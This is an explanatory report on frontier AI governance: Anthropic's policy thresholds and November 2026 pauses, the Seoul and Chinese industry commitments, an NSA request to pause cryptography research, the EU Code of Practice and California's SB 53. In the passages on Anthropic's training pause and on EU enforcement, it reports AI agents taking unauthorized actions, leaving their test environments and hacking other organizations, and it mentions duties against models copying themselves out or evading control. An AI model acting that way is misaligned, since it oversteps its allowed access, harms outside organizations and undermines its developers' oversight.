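In November 2026 Anthropic found that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's stock market filings. In one amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and in the next, on 10 November, it announced that it had. Anthropic based this finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible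 because the earlier one covered only that model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold for automated R&D. This gives some support to the claim that external review adds something to the policy.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this level, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. It would have to delay if, for instance, it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, and Anthropic itself judges that evidence.

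### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays in his essay. News reports ran some of them together, but they covered different things and had different terms:

- **General release:** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", in the words that Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes from the essay. This pushed back some launches. The condition for ending the pause is a standard that Anthropic sets.
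- **Internal use:** The company limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Training:** It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.
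- **Research use:** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy did not specifically require the pause on releases. It says only that Anthropic remains free to pause and would strongly consider it. The company paused because it found its safeguards inadequate, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause in that situation. This counts against the view that only a firm commitment will make a developer stop, although Anthropic is also free to resume releases at its own discretion.

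The effect of the delays is disputed. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. The two claims concern different effects, since a delay can shrink a company's lead without slowing the field much. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

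It is too early to say whether other developers will copy these delays. Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks earlier in the year, after two incidents that included unauthorized actions by one of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause. Anthropic may have been following the first lab or reacting to its own incidents.

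### The five questions applied to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose specific commitments bind only Anthropic. No state delegated the task or set any of the content. What authority the company has over others is entrepreneurial and mostly concerns how a framework is structured.

The company also holds nearly all the powers, and nobody outside it can approve, amend or revoke the policy. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice. Employees can report suspected breaches, which the company investigates itself. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures,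 but not whether its decisions were good.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic can therefore revise the voluntary policy without necessarily changing the compliance framework.

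## The Seoul commitments and other promises made at a government's request

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one. The other thirteen promised the two governments that they would do what Anthropic had first done without being asked. The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. Because governments were involved, the source of the commitments' authority is harder to identify than that of a policy one company wrote for itself.

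### What the companies promised

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that includes the original list of signatories. The sixteen companies include Amazon, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. All of them promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs set out the details, and each leaves the company an important choice.

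| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Which tests to run, and whether to use outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
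| IV | To follow a set process if a risk reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all | Whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| V | To keep investing in better assessments, thresholds and safeguards | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign people and resources to the work | Which people, and how many |
| VII | To report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
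| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether they take part |

Paragraph II is the most important, since paragraphs III and IV depend on the thresholds it calls for. It says a company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company should also take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". But the phrase "would be deemed intolerable" doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable, and in practice the company does.

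One signatory could set its cyberattack threshold at a model that can help an ordinary criminal break into a small firm's network, and another could set it at a model that can shut down a national power grid without human help. Both would comply with paragraph II if they explained their choice and gave examples.

So the governments settled that there must be thresholds and when the frameworks were due, but left open the level of the thresholds, the tests and most of the response. They did not agree on the level among themselves either. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union declared that they would work on thresholds for severe risks, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows that they aimed only to develop proposals with companies and others for discussion before the French summit.

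### Two earlier requests

Besides the eight paragraphs, the Seoul signatories affirmed a list of "current best practices", such as outside testing, protecting model weights and helping users recognize AI-generated content. The list's eight items match, in the same order and often in the same words, eight promises that seven companies had made at the White House in July 2023. All seven later signed at Seoul.

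AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet from the White House event. In it, the Biden administration claimed to have "secured" the promises but also credited the companies with choosing to make them. The administration added that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, so the companies signed knowing that binding rules might follow. They intended the promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

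The White House promises did little more than name topics. They included no thresholds and no duty to publish a framework. Some called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

Later in 2023 the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies. The accompanying guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had published its policy about a month before the guidance, but OpenAI published its framework afterwards. This weakens the case that OpenAI was following Anthropic unprompted, since a government had by then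 asked for something similar.

### Which kind of authority fits the text

The Seoul commitments were not delegation on Green's test, which requires a state to transfer decision-making power. The United Kingdom and South Korea transferred none. The companies could already decide when their own models were too dangerous to release, because no state had claimed that decision. The commitments do resemble delegation in that the two governments announced a task with a subject and a deadline, and companies set about carrying it out.

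The two governments were also badly placed to make such a grant. Under the commitments, a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Nine of the sixteen original signatories had their headquarters in the United States, two (Naver and Samsung) in South Korea, and none in the United Kingdom, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The home government that a signatory might consult about its thresholds was therefore usually not one of the two that had announced the commitments.

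The second reading is that authority at Seoul was entrepreneurial and the governments just endorsed what leading developers already did. This reading explains much of what the commitments contain. Thresholds, matching safeguards and conditions for stopping were in Anthropic's 2023 policy, and the British announcement asked developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", which suggests that the existing ones were acceptable. The reading explains less well why thirteen other companies promised to write frameworks by the same date. Some might have followed Anthropic eventually, but the summit gave them an occasion to commit and set a deadline.

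The text of the commitments names no drafters. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, calls them industry-led, but he also describes the two governments as trying to build a consensus by engaging with developers. The governments and the developers probably both contributed to the text.

Orchestration describes the Seoul commitments best. The governments invited willing companies to sign and offered them guidance and a prominent venue, but could not command them. They also had the orchestrator's usual problem of depending on volunteers. Singer reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there.

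The Seoul commitments are an imperfect example of orchestration. In the cases that Abbott and colleagues describe, the enlisted groups mostly governed others, whereas at Seoul governments got each company to promise to regulate itself. The only private rule-making that reached other companies was the earlier work on what a framework should look like.

### No approval, sanction or withdrawal

Delegated authority would normally come with supervision, but nobody supervises the companies under the Seoul commitments. No public body has to approve a company's framework, so none can reject a threshold that is too high. Companies have a commercial reason to set thresholds high or to find that their models fall just short. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and recommends thresholds that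 outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. The Seoul text provides only partly for outside verification and not at all for government enforcement.

There is also no penalty for breaking a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the frameworks that followed are too vague for outsiders to detect a breach. At the British government's earlier summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers voluntarily agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

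The two governments at Seoul also lacked the power to withdraw authority from the companies, which is easier to overlook. They could take back only a place on a list. A company removed from it would be embarrassed, perhaps badly, but could still set its own thresholds and release its own models.

The companies, by contrast, have a good deal of room to change their minds. The commitments allow them to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they announce the changes and give reasons. Since this wording covers all eight paragraphs, it arguably applies even to the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and published its reasons at length. One could see that as a retreat from paragraph IV or as a proper use of the clause on changes, and nobody is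 responsible for deciding which it is.

### China's commitments and the state behind them

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed six promises from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired them, because some of the language is identical. But the promises, recorded in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), leave out the most demanding parts of the Seoul text. Companies define their own "realistic" risk baselines, but they don't promise to halt a model that exceeds them or to publish a framework by a given date. The Chinese text has more on securing data and infrastructure, and covers open-source models, which many Chinese developers release. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing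 wanted AI to boost the economy.

The AIIA looks like a trade association, but it has much closer ties to the state than the name suggests:

- China's leadership set up industry alliances as part of its AI strategy, and the state sometimes uses the AIIA to choose which companies receive subsidies, as Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance, according to Singer. The ministry also houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that announced the commitments.
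- CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and its president is the alliance's secretary-general.
- A former vice minister from the same ministry chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

The commitments cite no law or ministry order, and their text describes industry self-regulation, so close ties to the ministry don't amount to a grant of authority. On paper this is orchestration again, but a ministry with this much influence over the alliance hardly needs to issue an order. Whether CAICT counts as a non-state actor is also debatable. If we treat it as part of the ministry, the state helped write the promises, and the only private part is the risk baselines that each company sets.

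The signatories also had reason to expect that binding rules might follow. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from the AIIA in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which CAICT led and launched in Shanghai in July 2025, expanded the 2024 promises with one to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk fields and another on international cooperation. CAICT said it would follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing, which is more than the Seoul text provides for but is not a penalty.

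### New Delhi drops the thresholds

The February 2026 summit in India produced another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two promises. The companies would publish anonymized data on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, and would improve testing across languages and cultures.

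Neither promise involves a threshold for severe risk. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. The summit was also a case of orchestration, but by a government with a different goal. A host that relies on willing companies can choose what to ask them for, and the next host does not have to ask for the same thing.

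### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking agency, then reportedly asked them to pause this research.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) listed restrictions of their own. They had limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

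Two days later, however, Reuters cited anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. The joint statement does not rule out a pause, since the companies neither announced nor denied one.

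The pause and the restrictions have different sources. At Seoul, governments asked companies to write their own rules. In this case, the NSA chose the rule and asked the companies to stop the research. If they paused, they were deferring to public authority, even though the agency apparently had no formal order to back up its request. The restrictions in the joint statement are private rules, which the companies adopted while consulting the government closely on what to disclose.

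A company may also find it harder to refuse the NSA than the host of a summit. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer that expects the same officials to examine its next model has a strong reason to agree to a request about the current one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object, and said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such choices about code-breaking research. His acceptance makes the arrangement a case of authority in Hall and Biersteker's sense, at least for OpenAI.

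The NSA is now considering rules that would go further, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A formal requirement would make clear what happens to an American company that refuses, but it would not reach developers abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to continue the research that American ones give up. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had so far lost nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

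## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Seoul commitments are not legally binding, but the EU's 2024 AI Act imposes legal duties on any company that offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU. The Act states these duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice published on 10 July 2025 describes one detailed way to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed outside experts to lead the writing of the Code, and the companies it covers commented on the drafts.

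### From the AI Act to a signature

Article 53 of the Act mostly requires paperwork from providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU market. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

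Article 55 does not list the tests to run or set a level at which a risk becomes too great. The legislators left such details to codes of practice, and *Article 56* tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to "encourage and facilitate" them. The first code took shape in five steps:

1. The AI Office brought in model providers, civil society groups, academics and other experts.
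2. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Nine of them, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), were responsible for the safety and security part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.
3. Over nine months the chairs wrote several drafts and revised them in response to comments. For the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), participants had until 30 March to send their views.
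4. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.
5. Companies signed, and could then point to the Code as evidence that they met their duties under the Act.

Under Article 56, the AI Office only encourages, facilitates and invites, which sounds like orchestration. But the Commission was in a much stronger position than the hosts of the Seoul summit, because it could have written common rules itself if the Code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office had found it inadequate. A company that disliked the draft had to weigh it against Commission rules over which it might have had less influence. The chairs finished the Code ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before the Commission could have stepped in.

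The original Act also let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments from July 2026, removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. This saves them some work and makes the regulator more predictable. But the Code's own objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could in principle do everything in the Code and still lose a case.

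### What the safety chapter fixes and what it leaves to the company

The Code has three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs say in its opening statement that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies (*Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit). They warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

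Under the chapter, each signatory writes a safety framework and sets "risk tiers", which serve the same purpose as capability thresholds. The chapter is far more specific than the Seoul commitments about how to do this, but the company still sets the most important numbers.

| Subject | What the chapter fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to cover | At least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic |
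| Risk tiers | They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not have reached at least one | Where each tier lies |
| Acceptance | The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable after a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
| Evaluations | At least state-of-the-art methods and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Which tests to run and whom to hire |
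| Security | Protection against insiders and well-equipped criminal groups | Which other attackers to prepare for |
| Reporting | The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model | What to leave out of the public summary |

Some of the Code's requirements are quite exact. For example, a signatory must be able to resist outside attackers equivalent to roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. That probably describes a capable criminal gang, and a hostile state could spend much more.

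The tiers matter most, because the decision to release a model depends on them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they will tolerate but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This constrains any single decision, but the constraint is weaker over a longer period because a signatory can revise its framework. It must then record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the full new version within five business days of approving it. A company could still loosen its threshold for cyberattacks, but a regulator with the power to ask questions would know.

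The standard the chapter uses most often is "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best. If the leading developers adopt a better way to test for dangerous abilities, other signatories may have to match it, even though nobody has amended the Code. Researchers and companies with no formal role in the Code can also influence what it requires in this way, and their influence is entrepreneurial. The Code has also influenced private work. In August 2025, METR released a safety framework template that drew mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies (METR, 2025).

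### One risk, from identification to release

Suppose a signatory has trained a new model that is good at writing software and may therefore be good at attacking it. The tiers in this example are invented, but the steps come from the chapter.

1. The company identifies the risk. It cannot leave out cyberattacks, because they are one of the four specified risks. It writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to find a flaw in the software that hospitals use.
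2. It analyzes the risk. It gathers information on past attacks and rival models, and then tests its own. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as the gang could, for example by giving it tools or training away its refusals. Outside evaluators run tests too, unless the company has searched for qualified ones without success or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough, and it need not give a figure.
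3. It compares the results with its tiers. Say the first tier is helping a novice to carry out known attacks, the second is finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and the third is attacking a power grid without human help. The model has reached the first tier and fallen just short of the second. Since tests can miss abilities, the safety margin might lead the company to treat it as a second-tier model.
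4. It decides whether to proceed. If its framework accepts second-tier models only with strong filters on dangerous requests, and the filters work, it can release the model. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the release, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. It reports to the AI Office. The Model Report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that judgment, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is due by the day of release, though a company acting in good faith can send a shorter one first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

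Unlike the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism, the AI Office does not approve anything in advance, and it may receive the full reasoning after the model is released to the public. As under the Seoul commitments, a competitor could set its tiers differently and release an equally capable model without filters. It would have to justify this in writing, and the AI Office might not accept the justification, but the chapter contains no number that would settle the disagreement.

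### Who signed, and what it costs to refuse

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, to which the safety chapter may never be relevant.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Its objection was therefore not to the part that deals with catastrophic risks. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both signed the Chinese commitments of 2024, are not on the Commission's list either.

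A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. It must show that it complies by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore still have to explain its measures by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. xAI is in the same position as Meta on transparency and copyright.

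Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. But a company that withdraws still has to satisfy the same regulator, probably with more paperwork. So the experts who wrote the Code have some influence even over companies that never accepted it.

A company still has a sensible reason to refuse to sign the Code if it thinks the Act requires less. It can say so, do less, and defend its reading of the law if the Commission disagrees. Signing would make that argument harder. This fits Meta's complaint that the Code goes too far. The Commission suggests making the case with a gap analysis but does not require one.

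Signatories also have some say over how the Code develops. They belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, but it must invite signatories to sign any new version and so cannot impose amendments on them.

### The standards meant to replace the Code

A company can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* explains. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of three European standards organizations writes at the Commission's request. The two most involved in AI, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Their committees rely on outside experts, many of whom work for the companies that will use the standards.

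First the Commission sends a formal request that sets the subject and a deadline. If the organizations accept, their committees draft a text and the national members vote on it. The Commission then checks the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This presumption gives the company better protection than the Code does.

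This is delegation in the strict sense, because the Commission assigns the task before the work begins and can reject the outcome or later withdraw its legal effect. EU law limits how much discretion the Commission may delegate, so it must keep the final check. Unlike the auditors in the Clean Development Mechanism, the private bodies here write the rules.

Progress on standards has been slow. According to the July 2026 amendments, late standards and other delays made the Act a heavier burden than expected. Those standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, not frontier models. The amendments also require the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but again for high-risk systems. In December 2026, frontier developers still relied on the Code's safety chapter.

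A standards committee probably could not keep up with frontier models. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times within a few months, and a committee that needs years to agree on a test may finish after the test has become too easy. The committee might instead adopt much of the Code. The chairs hoped for something like this and called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". If the committee does adopt it, the experts' choices about process could outlast the Code, probably including the choice to let each company set its own tiers.

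### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It also promised to be patient with signatories that needed time to implement the full Code. In late July 2026, shortly before that first year ended, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

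*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

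The Commission would also have five years to impose a fine under the draft procedural rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The Code's first big test concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the AI Office sent both companies questions after their AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organizations. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had since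 changed its safety practices.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defense, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this.

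Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. They also agree to isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves to outside systems, and to send a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend what the Act covers. If the Act's research exemption applies, signatories' promises about internal testing are hardly more binding than those made at the Seoul summit.

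Even where the law clearly applies, the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk reports on, several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU should be able to verify. The chairs had a similar worry in 2025. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought it would have to pay much better and hire faster to attract them.

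### The five questions applied to the Code

Independent chairs wrote the Code, and each signatory writes its own framework within it. The Code binds those who sign it, but only the AI Act carries penalties, and the Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code.

The EU delegated the authority to write the code before drafting began. Legislators provided for codes of practice in 2024, and the Commission then appointed chairs to write one. The legislators fixed the duties and the subjects a code should cover. The chairs added most of the procedure and let companies set the levels of the risk tiers.

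The Commission holds most of the powers. It can judge a code inadequate and replace it with common rules, and it can punish a company that breaks the Act. But it cannot amend the Code for existing signatories without their consent, and the Code gives it no power to approve a framework or a risk tier before a company releases a model.

The drafting of the Code is therefore delegated authority, although Article 56 uses softer language. The frameworks are closer to enforced self-regulation, but without the prior approval that Braithwaite wanted. Unlike the two nonprofits behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the chairs had very little lasting authority. On the day the Commission published the Code, the chairs could only issue a list of recommendations for what it should do next, including regular updates and a way to make emergency changes.

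## State laws that make developers write and follow their own rules

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write a framework, publish it and follow it, and lets the attorney general sue a developer that fails to. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is quite exact about procedure but leaves most of the substance open. The legislators did not decide how a developer should test a model or when it should hold one back. They did not appoint experts to decide these questions either, and California has no equivalent of the EU's Code of Practice.

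### Whom the law covers

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which exceed both its computing threshold of 10^26 operations and its revenue threshold of $500 million.

| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Must write, publish and follow one |
| Report with each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as its intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
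| Critical safety incidents | Must report them to the state | The same |
| Risks from internal use | No duty | Must send the state regular summaries |
| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no contracts that silence them | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

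The penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would break the law if it concealed an incident, but the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty from it under that clause.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because the gang is overseeing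 the model.

### What a framework must address

A large developer's framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. Defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them
3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
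5. Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework
7. Securing the weights of unreleased models
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. Managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The verb "approaches" gives developers wide discretion. A developer could write that it hires outside evaluators when it sees a need for them, and that would describe its approach. The item on thresholds gives similar discretion. A developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, which implies that it has some, but the statute sets no number or test and gives no method for choosing one.

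Before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told legislators in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a framework with very few safeguards might satisfy the statute if the developer was candid about having so few.

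The paperwork duties are firmer. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish its report on a new frontier model by the day of its release. It can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### An invented example: two developers and one test

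Suppose two large developers use the same test of how much a model helps with making biological weapons, scored from 0 to 100 percent. Developer A's framework requires strong filters on dangerous requests once a model scores 50 percent, while Developer B's requires the same filters at 80 percent. Each company trains a frontier model that scores 65 percent.

Developer A must install the filters because its own framework requires them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if A doesn't follow its framework. Developer B can release its model without them. Both obey the law, although their models are equally dangerous by this test. B must summarize its assessment and the result when it releases the model, so a careful reader might notice that A's framework would have required filters. That could embarrass B, but it wouldn't give the attorney general grounds to seek a penalty.

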